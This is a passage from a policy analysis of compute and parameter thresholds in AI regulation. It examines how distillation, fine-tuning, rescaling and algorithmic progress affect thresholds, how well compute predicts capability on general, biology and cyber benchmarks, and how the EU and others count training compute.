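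A developer can also grow a large model from a small one, by copying the small model's parameters into part of the large one and then training the result. Pistillo and Villalobos collect experiments in which this saved between 20% and 76% of the compute. The highest figure comes from an image model, while the savings for the language models, all small by current standards, run from about 22% to 60%. In one case, growing a model halved the compute, and training the initial small model took only 1% of the total. A law that counts cumulative compute would include that 1% but not the half the developer saved. Pistillo and Villalobos would therefore lower the American threshold for such models to 5 × 10^25, or even 2 × 10^25. They would also count extra inference compute, which no current threshold does.

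Developers can also combine models to get better results. Harned cites an experiment in which six openly available models, each trained with less than 10^26 operations, together beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on an automated test of which answers people prefer. A law could add up the training compute of all six, but the total would be a poor measure of their combined ability, because much of what the models learned overlaps.

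### The 15% proposal for fine-tuning

Fine-tuning adds compute to an existing model, so the legal question is whether that compute counts toward the threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos proposed that the United States count it only when it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. They state that fine-tuning brings a statistically significant improvement once it reaches 14.4%.

They did not fine-tune any models to find this out. A footnote derives the figure from the Chinchilla scaling law, which describes pre-training. They estimate that the loss has a standard deviation of about 1%, and conclude that it must fall by about 2% before anyone can be 95% sure of an improvement. They then assume that loss falls in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.15, and calculate

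0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

which means 14.4% more compute.

The calculation appears to be wrong because the exponent of 0.15 in the Chinchilla formula applies only to the part of the loss above E, the floor that no amount of training can remove. With the original constants, a model of the best size at 10^25 operations has a loss of about 1.85, of which only 0.16 is above the floor. Using 14.4% more compute lowers that 0.16 by 2%, which lowers the total loss by less than 0.2%, a change too small to detect by the paper's own standard. Lowering the total loss by 2% would take nearly six times the compute.

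A corrected figure wouldn't help much, because fine-tuning usually uses data chosen for a particular purpose, and its effect depends more on the choice of data than on the amount. The same paper shows three families of models that improved on various tests after fine-tuning with less than 10% of their training compute. It also cites a method that greatly improved performance with 0.1% to 1%. DeepSeek's R1 is an even clearer example, because its reinforcement learning used well under 15% of the compute used to train V3 and so probably wouldn't have counted under the proposal.

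The better argument for a 15% line is that it exempts nearly everyone who fine-tunes a model. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in pre-training, and by the end of 2024 Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models. But the line also creates a gap that a simple running total would not. If a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and fine-tunes it with another 1.25 × 10^25, the total is above 10^26, but the fine-tuning would not be counted under the proposal because it is just under 14% of the original training compute.

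The proposal responded to the American executive order, which didn't specify whether fine-tuning counted. Cumulative counting in European and Californian law stops a developer from avoiding the threshold by splitting one long training run into two shorter ones, and the European one-third rule covers companies that modify someone else's model. But cumulative counting can't detect fine-tuning that uses little compute and makes a model much more dangerous.

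### Rescaling a network

Measures of effective complexity can change when a network's weights are rescaled, even if its outputs stay the same, a weakness that parameter count and training compute don't share. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) studies networks built from rectified units, which pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Multiplying all the weights in one layer by 10 and dividing those in the next layer by 10 leaves every output unchanged, but it makes the curvature of the loss 100 times smaller along the first layer's directions and 100 times larger along the second's.

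Effective dimensionality can change when a model's parameters change but the function it computes does not. Suppose the model y = abx is fitted to the rule y = 6x, the loss is half the squared error, and the inputs have an average square of 1. At a perfect fit, the only nonzero curvature is a² + b². It is 13 when a = 2 and b = 3, and about 3,600 when a = 60 and b = 0.1. If the cut-off z is 100, MacKay's count is 0.12 in the first case and 0.97 in the second.

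Dinh and colleagues proved that this kind of rescaling can make many curvatures in a deep network arbitrarily large at once. In networks that use weight normalisation, which stores the length of a group of weights separately from its direction, rescaling can also make them arbitrarily small. It does not reduce capability and needs no further training.

Current language models are built differently but allow similar changes. Attention compares tokens by multiplying two sets of numbers, called queries and keys, so doubling one and halving the other does not change the result. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) lists this rescaling, and a similar one for another pair of attention matrices, as exact. It excludes layers that use GELU, a smoother alternative to the rectified unit, because rescaling them changes the function. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) shows that Llama-type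 models also allow rescaling in their other layers.

Maddox and colleagues knew about the problem and compared only models with the same parameterisation. That works in a laboratory, but regulators have to compare models from companies that design and store them differently.

Some measures are immune, at least in theory:

- **The local learning coefficient.** *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) proves that rescaling leaves its true value unchanged. Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, rescaled a small network by factors spanning eight orders of magnitude, and their estimate stayed constant. But they used their knowledge of the factor to adjust the estimation procedure by hand, which a regulator could not do with an unfamiliar model.
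- **Information-based effective dimension.** *Bayesian Effective Dimension from Information Growth* (2025) defines it as 2I/log n, where I is the information that n data points give about the parameters. Relabelling the parameters doesn't change I. The measure describes a model together with its prior assumptions and data, however, so it does not give a single number for a finished network.
- **The limit of Fisher effective dimension.** Reversible rescaling can't change the rank of the Fisher matrix, which sets the limit that *The power of quantum neural networks* derives. With a finite amount of data, the value still depends on the choice of coordinates.

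Researchers have also corrected the curvature measures for rescaling. *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) multiplies the curvature by the squared size of the weights. In the example, the curvature along a is b², and multiplying it by a² gives 36 in both cases. This correction is designed for rescaling whole layers, while the transformer papers describe changes to single attention heads and units. *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (2023) divides the curvature by a metric, a rule for measuring distance between parameter settings. That works if the metric changes with the parameters, but a regulator who doesn't know the weights were rescaled would use the wrong metric.

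Rescaling a model can probably change its measured intrinsic dimension. Researchers measure it by training the model, and *Same Function, Different Trajectory* shows that standard training methods take a different path when they start from a rescaled copy.

A law could deal with rescaling by naming a measure that rescaling doesn't affect, or by requiring developers to put their weights into a standard form before measuring them. The result would still depend on the test data and the estimation settings, which developers could choose to suit themselves unless the law fixed them too.

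### Avoidance and ordinary engineering

Nearly all of this research has a commercial purpose and would happen without any regulation. Lasby and colleagues, most of them at the chip company Cerebras, wanted large models to fit into less memory, and Rasymas and Kvedaras wanted to cut a web host's running costs. Developers distil models because small ones are cheaper to run.

There appears to be no documented case of a developer deliberately changing a model, or dividing up its training, to escape a legal duty. Cohere warned in 2024 that thresholds could encourage developers to game them, but it gave no example and, as a developer, had an interest in the argument. The hidden teachers described by Harned and by Pistillo and Villalobos are hypothetical. But the lack of cases is only weak evidence that such avoidance is rare. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out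 that regulators rely on the figures developers report and have no independent technical means of checking whether someone has got round a threshold by distillation, fine-tuning or training spread over many sites.

A total just below a threshold doesn't prove that a developer meant to avoid it. The 6ND formula puts DeepSeek-V4-Pro just below the European threshold, but DeepSeek published the figures used in that estimate. Better evidence of intent would be an internal document, or a training run that a developer stopped early and resumed under another name.

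Deliberate avoidance and honest efficiency gains need different remedies. A rule against avoidance could punish a company that hides a teacher model or splits a training run, if the regulator can prove why the company did it. The rule would not cover an honest developer whose efficient model falls below the threshold but is as dangerous as one above it. To cover that model, a law needs a lower threshold or a power like the European Commission's to designate individual models by what they can do. Designation works only if the regulator notices the model and tests it.

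| Measure | What moves it | Cost in capability | Available remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | Pruning | With half the experts gone: 1 to 2 points on writing code, 6 to 14 on multiple choice | Use the count before pruning |
| Active parameters | Sparser design | Little, if total parameters rise | Count total parameters too |
| Size in memory | Quantisation | Grows as the number of bits falls | Fix the number of bits per parameter |
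| Training compute | Distillation | None at 60% less compute in one comparison | Add the teacher's compute |
| Training compute | Growing a small model | None at 22% to 60% less compute in small language models | Lower the threshold for grown models |
| Training compute | Leaving fine-tuning out of the total | None | Count cumulatively |
| Curvature-based complexity | Rescaling | None | Require a standard form or an immune measure |
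| Local learning coefficient | Estimation settings | None | Fix the settings and test data |

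## Released models: how well size and compute have predicted dangerous capability

The experiments so far show what developers can do with pruning, distillation and better training methods. Released models also show what developers have done in practice, and how well a regulator could have guessed a model's abilities from its size or training compute alone.

### Compute and general ability at one date

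*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) combined language models' scores on twelve tests into a single capability score. Among base models, this score's rank correlation with training compute was 0.965, where 1 means the two measures put the models in the same order and 0 means the orders are unrelated. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) found a much weaker relationship across 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with compute explaining only 32% of the variation in MMLU-Pro scores.

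The two results differ mostly because they cover different models. Ren and colleagues used a few dozen well-known models, ranging from half a billion parameters to well over 100 billion, and almost any measure of size can rank such different models. They also averaged twelve tests, which removes some noise. Mertens and colleagues' larger dataset includes hundreds of models from small developers, many tuned for particular purposes. When they kept only models from ten major developers, compute's share rose to 45%.

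Even so, Mertens and colleagues found large differences between individual models. After allowing for compute, developer and release period, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute 41 times as effectively as those at the 10th. In their equation, a tenfold increase in compute raises the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79. With a 41-fold difference in efficiency, two models from the same developer, trained with the same compute in the same period, could therefore score 35% and 65%.

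Comparing compute with parameter count requires models for which both are known. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, gives estimates of training compute alongside scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions on which guessing scores 25%. Here is a sample of ten open models from January to July 2024.

| Model | Total parameters (active, if different) | Training compute | GPQA Diamond |
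|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 9 billion | 4.3 × 10^23 | 32% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 7.2 × 10^23 | 30% |
| DeepSeek LLM 67B | 67 billion | 8.0 × 10^23 | 21% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 236 billion (21 billion) | 1.0 × 10^24 | 42% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 236 billion (21 billion) | 1.3 × 10^24 | 43% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 27 billion | 2.1 × 10^24 | 35% |
| DBRX | 132 billion (36 billion) | 2.6 × 10^24 | 30% |
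| Llama 3 70B | 70 billion | 7.9 × 10^24 | 38% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 billion | 7.9 × 10^24 | 45% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 51% |

The rank correlation with the score is 0.64 for training compute, 0.67 for total parameters and 0.43 for active parameters. With ten models, the difference between the first two is too small to be meaningful. Active parameters have the weakest correlation mainly because two DeepSeek models use few parameters per token and score well. So within a single half-year, total parameter count predicted the score about as well as compute did. The largest model came first by every measure.

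Across a wider set of models, Epoch found that most models below 10^24 operations barely beat guessing, and that each tenfold increase in compute above that level added about 12 percentage points to scores. Compute also seems to predict how well a model can perform after post-training better than how well it performs straight after pre-training. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) found that the best scores developers reached after post-training rose consistently with compute, while base models trained with more compute often scored lower than ones trained with less. This supports using compute as a first filter, since a regulator needs to know what a model could do after further training.

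### Parameter count across years

Parameter count is a much worse predictor of capability over longer periods. The leading models grew from 117 million parameters in GPT-1 to an estimated 1.8 trillion in GPT-4, and then shrank. According to *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024), the leading models of late 2024 had about a tenth as many parameters as GPT-4 but were more capable. A threshold of one trillion parameters, set to cover GPT-4, would have missed its successors within two years. Total counts have since risen again with sparser designs such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters.

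*Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) measures how fast smaller models catch up with larger ones. It defines a model's capability density as the number of parameters a reference model would need to get the same scores, divided by the number the model actually has. A 10-billion-parameter model that performs like a 40-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 4. Across 29 open base models, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months, according to a summary in *Condensing Law of Security Information* (2026). At that rate, a 40-billion-parameter model matches a 500-billion-parameter model from a year earlier, and after two years, about 3 billion parameters are enough.

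A trend this steep probably doesn't hold for every ability. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compared how well 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026 recall facts. If density had doubled every 3.5 months for this ability too, models of a fixed size should have gained about 15 percentage points a year. They gained about 1.6, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Developers have learned to make small models reason well, but they apparently haven't found a way to make them store more facts. Parameter count alone explained 82% of the variation, and a tenfold increase in parameters added about 15 points.

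Factual recall is therefore the one ability that a fixed parameter threshold would have continued to track. That could matter for biological weapons, where an attacker may need obscure technical knowledge, and would matter less for finding software flaws, where the model can read the code. Recall is still a weak basis for a law, because a small model with a search engine can look up much of what it can't recall.

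Researchers have rarely compared measures of effective complexity across many released models. *DV-Lens* (2026), an exception, proposes a complexity score based on how a model's parameters are organised, and reports that the score is associated with capability rankings across 17 model families. In a test of whether a developer could inflate the score by cheating, training six models on the answers to five benchmarks improved their benchmark rankings but hardly changed their complexity rankings. This would protect a regulator against models that have memorised a test. However, the score might also hardly change when fine-tuning gives a model a real and dangerous skill.

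### Why a good correlation doesn't keep a threshold up to date

Even if compute correlates perfectly with capability, a fixed compute threshold can stop catching models of the same capability as methods improve. Suppose compute ranked models perfectly by capability in both 2023 and 2026, but better methods cut the compute needed for any given capability by a factor of 27 between those years. A model as capable as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2023 would then need only 3.7 × 10^24 in 2026, and a 10^26 threshold would miss it.

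Pooling several years of models hides this problem, because compute and capability have both risen over time. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.88 between capability and release date across 757 models, so a regulator could have made a good guess at a model's capability from its release date alone.

Training compute at the frontier has also grown fivefold a year since 2020, or 125-fold over three years, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). As developers spend more, a fixed threshold therefore covers more and more ordinary commercial models, while a growing number of models as capable as its original targets stay below it.

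Growth in training compute doesn't explain all the recent progress either. Epoch's capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, rose by 6 points a year for the best models without step-by-step reasoning. Since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the top score has risen by 14 points a year. Epoch reports no matching jump in the growth of training compute, so better methods, including using more inference compute, probably explain much of the difference.

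### Effective compute: what 10^26 means three years later

Effective compute expresses these improvements as extra training compute: it is a model's actual compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since some reference date. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that gain from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Their method, which Epoch also uses for its index, estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, so that it can compare models that never took the same tests. They then fitted

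capability = k log(compute) + b

where the logarithm is natural, k is about 0.168 and b rises as methods improve.

On this scale GPT-4 scored 1.60 in March 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 2.22 about two years later. The difference of 0.62 corresponds to a 40-fold increase in effective compute (exp(0.62/0.168)). Epoch estimates that training took 2.1 × 10^25 operations for GPT-4 and 3.4 × 10^25 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an increase of only 1.6 times. The remaining factor of 25 comes from greater efficiency, which improved about fivefold a year. This includes the benefit of reasoning at length before answering, which Claude did and GPT-4 did not.

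If efficiency doubles every N months, after t months a developer needs only 10^26 / 2^(t/N) operations for what once took 10^26. With a doubling time of eight months, that is 4.4 × 10^24 operations after three years. The table shows the results for several published estimates of the doubling time over the three years after October 2023, when the US executive order introduced the 10^26 threshold.

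| Source of estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Doubling time | Compute that matches 10^26 three years earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2.1 times | 11 months | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Epoch's 2024 study | 3 times | 8 months | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| Mertens and colleagues | about 3.5 times | 7 months | 2.3 × 10^24 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 times | 5 months | 4.6 × 10^23 |
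| Epoch newsletter, best guess | 10 times | 4 months | 1.0 × 10^23 |
| MIRI, median | 16 times | 3 months | 2.4 × 10^22 |

By every estimate except the lowest, a new model as capable as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2023 now falls below both the European and American thresholds. If training efficiency triples each year, a model trained with 10^26 operations in late 2026 has an effective compute of 2.7 × 10^27 by 2023 standards.

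The estimates vary widely, and each is very uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of ten times a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures how quickly the least compute used to reach each level of capability has fallen, and finds a median of 16 and a weighted average of about 60. In the discussion of the post, its author prefers the median because outliers affect it less. Epoch reports the author's overall guess as 20, with an 80% range of 2 to 200. Ho and colleagues had enough data to estimate k for only three families of models, all of them Meta's, with four models in each. Their estimate of the annual gain ranges from 1 to 50, depending on the family.

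The highest rates can't plausibly have applied to all abilities for three years. If the compute needed for the same performance fell tenfold each year, a model at the European Commission's general-purpose threshold of 10^23 operations, which might have a few billion parameters, would now equal a 2023 model trained with five times GPT-4's compute. If it fell 60-fold each year, matching that 2023 model would take only 5 × 10^20 operations, less than a 1-billion-parameter model uses to train on 100 billion tokens. Rates between three and six times a year are easier to reconcile with individual models, though one comparison implies a faster gain. DeepSeek-V2 beat the June 2023 version of GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond by 42% to 33% eleven months later, with about a twentieth of the compute, but this is one pair of models and one test.

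As Epoch points out, some of the measured gain comes from uncounted compute, such as the compute used to train a distilled model's teacher. Developers also train for popular benchmarks, which raises scores more than general ability. A law that counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, as the European one does, would include some of the missing compute, so its threshold should become outdated slightly more slowly than the table suggests.

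### Do efficiency gains depend on scale?

The table assumes that a new method saves the same proportion of compute for everyone. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) disputes this. In its experiments, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM, the design that transformers replaced, at 10^15 operations, and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. The paper extrapolates to a total efficiency gain of more than 20,000-fold at 10^23 operations. It attributes most of the efficiency gained between 2017 and 2023 to two changes whose benefits grow with scale: the move to transformers, and the rebalancing of parameters and data after Chinchilla.

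If that is right, a developer with a small budget gains much less from new methods than the average rate implies, and a fixed threshold becomes outdated more slowly for the models below it. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, so the result for 10^23 is extrapolated across five orders of magnitude. They also didn't cover post-training, and the paper takes its figure for better data from earlier work.

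Released models suggest that small developers have gained a great deal. Mertens and colleagues measured the least compute needed to reach a modest score of 15% on MMLU-Pro, adjusted for guessing. Over the period they studied, it fell 50-fold among major developers and almost 8,000-fold when small developers were included. Both results could be true, because new architectures may favour large training runs while better data and distillation favour small models. The gains from better data and distillation are more worrying for regulation because they apply to models below the threshold. But the 8,000-fold figure depends on a few exceptional models at a low level of ability, and nobody has shown a comparable fall at the level where models become dangerous.

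### Biology and cyber scores

All of this concerns general ability. The best-known comparison of dangerous knowledge with compute is still by Ren and colleagues, who used the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security that stand in for knowledge useful to an attacker. They reversed the scores so that a higher number means a safer model. Their negative correlations therefore mean that dangerous knowledge rises steeply with both compute and general ability.

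| Subject | Rank correlation with training compute | Rank correlation with general capability |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Chemistry | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Computer security | 0.86 | 0.86 |

This is strong evidence that compute could sort the chat models of 2023 and early 2024 by what they knew, but much weaker evidence about how dangerous they were. The paper had compute figures for only 21 chat models, and someone who can answer a question about a pathogen can't necessarily grow one. The correlations are also about as high as those with ordinary ability, so these questions may mostly measure how much a model knows in general. Abilities tend to rise together. Epoch AI found typical correlations of 0.68 to 0.79 between pairs of benchmarks, whether or not they covered the same subject.

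Newer cyber tests measure whether a model can carry out tasks such as writing code that exploits a known flaw or taking over a simulated network. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen of these tests into a cyber index. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about three months ahead. There are no reliable compute figures for either model, so outsiders can't tell whether Mythos was ahead because of a larger training run.

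One comparison suggests that total compute may be too coarse a measure. In Epoch's index, an early internal checkpoint of Mythos Preview was close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability, and the version that Anthropic released to its partners in April was much stronger. Both came from the same development process, and a compute threshold that the checkpoint had already crossed would not have distinguished between them.

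Many of the benchmarks that people first used to compare Mythos with GPT-5.5 were too easy to show the difference between them, which became clear only with newer benchmarks such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym. The same problem affects any correlation between compute and danger at the top of the range, where the models that matter most to a regulator all score close to the maximum.

The largest companies don't keep their lead for long. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the best open-weight model on the cyber index, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind the best closed models. Epoch also cites a claim by AISLE, a security startup, that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos's abilities. Recognising a flaw is easier than exploiting it, and Mythos improved most at exploitation. But models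 far below any threshold may already be able to do the recognition part of an attack.

### Specialised biological models

These comparisons exclude models trained on DNA or proteins, because such models can't be tested with a general exam. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may be very capable in its field despite a low score on Epoch's index.

Biological models are also small by the standards of current law. Evo 2, a DNA model that the Arc Institute released in 2025, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9 trillion DNA letters, using roughly 2 × 10^24 operations. The largest version of ESM3, a protein model that EvolutionaryScale released in 2024, has 98 billion parameters and took about 10^24 operations. AlphaFold 2, which transformed the prediction of protein structures, has fewer than 100 million parameters. The revoked American executive order set a separate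 threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained on biological data, which would have covered Evo 2 and ESM3 but not AlphaFold 2. The main European and Californian duties apply only to general-purpose models, so they would not cover these models at any size.

Most uses of specialised models are harmless or beneficial, and size is a poor guide to which uses are harmful. The developers of Evo 2 left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants, to make the model less useful for designing pathogens. Putting those genomes back would barely change the parameter count or the training compute. A change in its objective made the drug-discovery tool MegaSyn dangerous. For specialised models, a regulator would learn more from the training data and the intended task than from any measure of scale.

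### Small models that beat large ones

Hooker collected examples of small language models that outperform much larger ones. Llama 3 8B easily beats Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B easily beats BLOOM 176B with only 4.5% as many parameters. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, a growing number of models with more than 13 billion parameters scored below the best model under that size.

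These examples are stronger evidence against parameter count than against compute. Falcon has about 22 times as many parameters as Llama 3 8B, but it used only about five times the compute because it trained on 3.5 trillion tokens and Llama on 15 trillion. The better-performing models were also newer, by about seven months in the first pair and nearly two years in the second. Hooker's data therefore show mainly how quickly an old large model falls behind, not whether a small model can be the most capable at any given date.

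Defenders of compute thresholds can reply that the most capable models of each period have been among those trained with the most compute. Mertens and colleagues support this view by attributing 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier to compute, but their figure is probably too high. They take Llama 2 70B as the best model of the year to September 2023, although OpenAI had released GPT-4 that March, using about 26 times as much compute by Epoch's estimates. Starting from Llama 2, a weaker model, exaggerates the later growth in frontier compute, which they put at nearly 5,000-fold. If compute grew fivefold a year, as Epoch estimates, and efficiency improved sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues found, compute accounts for just under half of the progress.

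The leading models of 2025 also fit the defenders' reply only loosely. The table lists their scores from Ho and colleagues and Epoch's information about their compute.

| Model | Capability score | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | Less than GPT-4.5 |
| Grok 4 | 2.51 | About 5 × 10^26 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.26 | About 1.5 × 10^26 (speculative) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 | About 3.4 × 10^25 |
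| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 | More than GPT-5 |

xAI's Grok 4 had the largest training run known to Epoch, but GPT-5 scored higher. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that some people suspect xAI lacked its rivals' improved methods. OpenAI's own models are a clearer counterexample, because GPT-5 did much better than GPT-4.5 with less training compute. At the slope Ho and colleagues estimated, GPT-4.5 would have needed about 28 times its compute to close the gap. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI achieved GPT-5's improvement by concentrating on post-training for a smaller model.

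A weaker version of the reply is still defensible, because a filter at 10^25 would have caught every model in the table with a compute estimate, even though it could not rank them. It is less certain that a filter at 10^26 would have caught them all. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is probably below that level, and Epoch's range for Claude Opus 4 (5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26) extends both below and above it.

The reply is almost impossible to test for 2026 because reliable public figures are lacking for the compute behind the top models. In September, the top three on Epoch's index were GPT-6 Astra with 166 points, Claude Fable 5.1 with 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 162. Missing compute figures affect the older results too. Denain (2025) notes in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* that Epoch's comparison left out many of the best models, such as OpenAI's o1, because they had no compute estimates.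 The published correlations therefore describe open and older models best. Even complete figures would provide only a few independent tests of whether compute predicts danger at the frontier, because a handful of companies train nearly all the leading models and often reuse their own data and methods.

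## Measuring and checking the numbers

A developer can calculate training compute from its records of the chips it used or from the model's design. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025) gives the fullest account of both methods. It is an external study written for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre and does not state official policy. The Commission's own counting rules, in an annex to its guidelines on general-purpose models (European Commission, 2025), differ enough from the study's that some models would be above a threshold under one set of rules and below it under the other.

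### Two ways to count operations

The hardware-based method multiplies four numbers:

C = number of chips × time in seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Peak speed is the manufacturer's figure for operations per second. Utilisation is the share of that speed the chips achieve. It is well below 100% because the chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for other calculations to finish. Erben and colleagues give a typical range of 20% to 60% for language models.

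Suppose a developer trains a model on 8,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 40 days, or about 3.5 million seconds. Each chip has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second with 16-bit numbers. At that speed, the chips would perform 2.7 × 10^25 operations in total.

| Utilisation | Training compute | European threshold of 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5.5 × 10^24 | Below |
| 30% | 8.2 × 10^24 | Below |
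| 40% | 1.1 × 10^25 | Above |
| 60% | 1.6 × 10^25 | Above |

The model crosses the threshold at a utilisation of about 37%, so someone who knew exactly which chips the developer used, and for how long, still couldn't tell whether the law's presumption applied. One of the Commission's worked examples, an image model that took 200,000 chip-hours on A100 chips, has the same weakness. At the assumed utilisation of 50%, the total is 1.08 × 10^23, just above the threshold for general-purpose models, but at 45% it would be just below.

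The parameter-based method estimates training compute as 6ND, where N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For Llama 3.1 405B, this gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, while a detailed calculation that Erben and colleagues report, which accounts for attention and the length of the training texts, gives 4.06 × 10^25. The Commission accepts the formula for dense transformers if the number of parameters is much larger than a twelfth of the number of tokens in the context. This looks like a mistake, because Kaplan and colleagues derived that condition for the model's width. Practically every language model meets the condition as written, including models trained on texts so long that the formula misses much of the computation.

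Erben and colleagues compared the methods on 23 models and found that the estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They want developers to report both estimates and regulators to use the geometric mean. (Their annex specifies the harmonic mean instead, but the two means differ by only about 1% when the estimates differ by a factor of 1.4.) A large gap between the estimates would be a reason to investigate.

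This cross-check gives a regulator independent evidence only if the utilisation figure comes from a source other than the developer's token count, such as counters on the chips or electricity records. The study defines utilisation as the number of tokens the chips process per second, multiplied by 6N and divided by the chips' combined peak speed. If a developer puts that figure into the hardware formula, the peak speed cancels out, leaving 6ND. The two estimates therefore agree even if the developer has misreported the number of tokens.

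The Commission lets providers choose either method and accepts an error of up to 30% of the reported figure. A provider could therefore report 7.7 × 10^24 in good faith for a model that had reached 10^25.

### What belongs in the total

Erben and colleagues would count a computation if it directly updates the final model's parameters, or if it produces training material that depends on the model's current state. Their example of the second kind is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Searching for each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations and training on it took about 10^11, so leaving out the search would miss more than 99% of the computation.

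| Item | Erben and colleagues | Commission guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Generating reusable synthetic data | Exclude | Include, unless the data is public |
| Training a teacher model | Exclude | Exclude |
| Training a reward model | Usually exclude | Exclude |
| Abandoned runs and failed experiments | Exclude | Exclude |
| Merged models | Count a shared base once, then add each model's further training | Include the training of the combined weights |
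| Existing models built into a mixture of experts | Count only the largest | Include the training of the combined weights |
| Low-precision operations | Count equally, with one exception | Count equally |
| Provider's training after release | Include | Include |

The biggest disagreement is over synthetic data. Erben and colleagues compare it to text written by people, because a developer can reuse it for other models and an auditor often can't tell which model wrote it. The Commission follows recital 111, which counts synthetic data. It also includes rejected samples, so a provider that generates 100 answers and trains on the best 10 must count the compute used to generate all 100. The Commission exempts publicly accessible data, and as the rule is worded, a provider could apparently lower its total by publishing its synthetic data.

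Auxiliary models, which help to train the main one, often add very little to total compute. The research institute AllenAI made Tülu 405B by further training Llama 3.1 405B, partly on pairs of better and worse answers. Erben and colleagues estimate that training on these pairs, including running a reference model, took about 5 × 10^20 operations, roughly 1/80,000 of the original training. They would excuse developers from tracking such techniques in detail if the techniques together use less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, guidance from an association of large AI companies, allows approximations of less than 5%. The 20% allowance is generous for a model near a threshold. If pre-training took 8.5 × 10^24 operations and the untracked techniques took 1.6 × 10^24, the reported figure would be below the European threshold, but the full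 total would be above it.

When a model is assembled from existing ones, the counting rule can change its compute total tenfold. Suppose a developer combines ten separately trained models, each of which took 2 × 10^24 operations, into one mixture-of-experts model. The Commission's rule appears to give 2 × 10^25. Erben and colleagues would count 2 × 10^24 plus any later training, because the combined model mostly draws on abilities its parts already had. They concede that developers could use the lower count to hide compute, though they found no evidence that any do.

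Low-precision arithmetic uses numbers with fewer bits. Halving the bits roughly doubles a chip's peak speed, so the 8,000 chips in the example would perform 2.2 × 10^25 operations at 40% utilisation if they used 8-bit numbers. The Commission and the Frontier Model Forum count every operation equally, whatever its precision. Erben and colleagues agree, because precision makes little difference to the ability of models trained with the same number of operations. But they make an exception for BitNet, a design with one-bit weights, and suggest replacing 6ND with as little as 0.16ND. They get 0.16 by dividing 6 by about 38, the factor by which BitNet reduces electricity use, not operations. A run of 10^26 operations would then be counted as 2.6 × 10^24.

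Under the Commission's rules, training that the provider itself does after releasing a model still counts toward the model's total compute. If a provider releases a model at 9 × 10^24 operations and later updates it with another 1.5 × 10^24, the model crosses the threshold. Providers therefore have to keep monitoring the total after release.

### Estimates from public information

Outsiders often know how many chips a company has but not how long or how efficiently it used them. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100 chips. Someone who knew only this, and assumed two to four months of training at 20% to 60% utilisation, would estimate between 1.7 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP. Meta's own figure of 3.8 × 10^25 is within that range, but the top of the range is about six times the bottom. Erben and colleagues cite earlier work in which the hardware and parameter methods agreed within a factor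 of two, even when researchers had to guess some of the inputs. But the two estimates can agree and still be wrong if both depend on the same mistaken guess.

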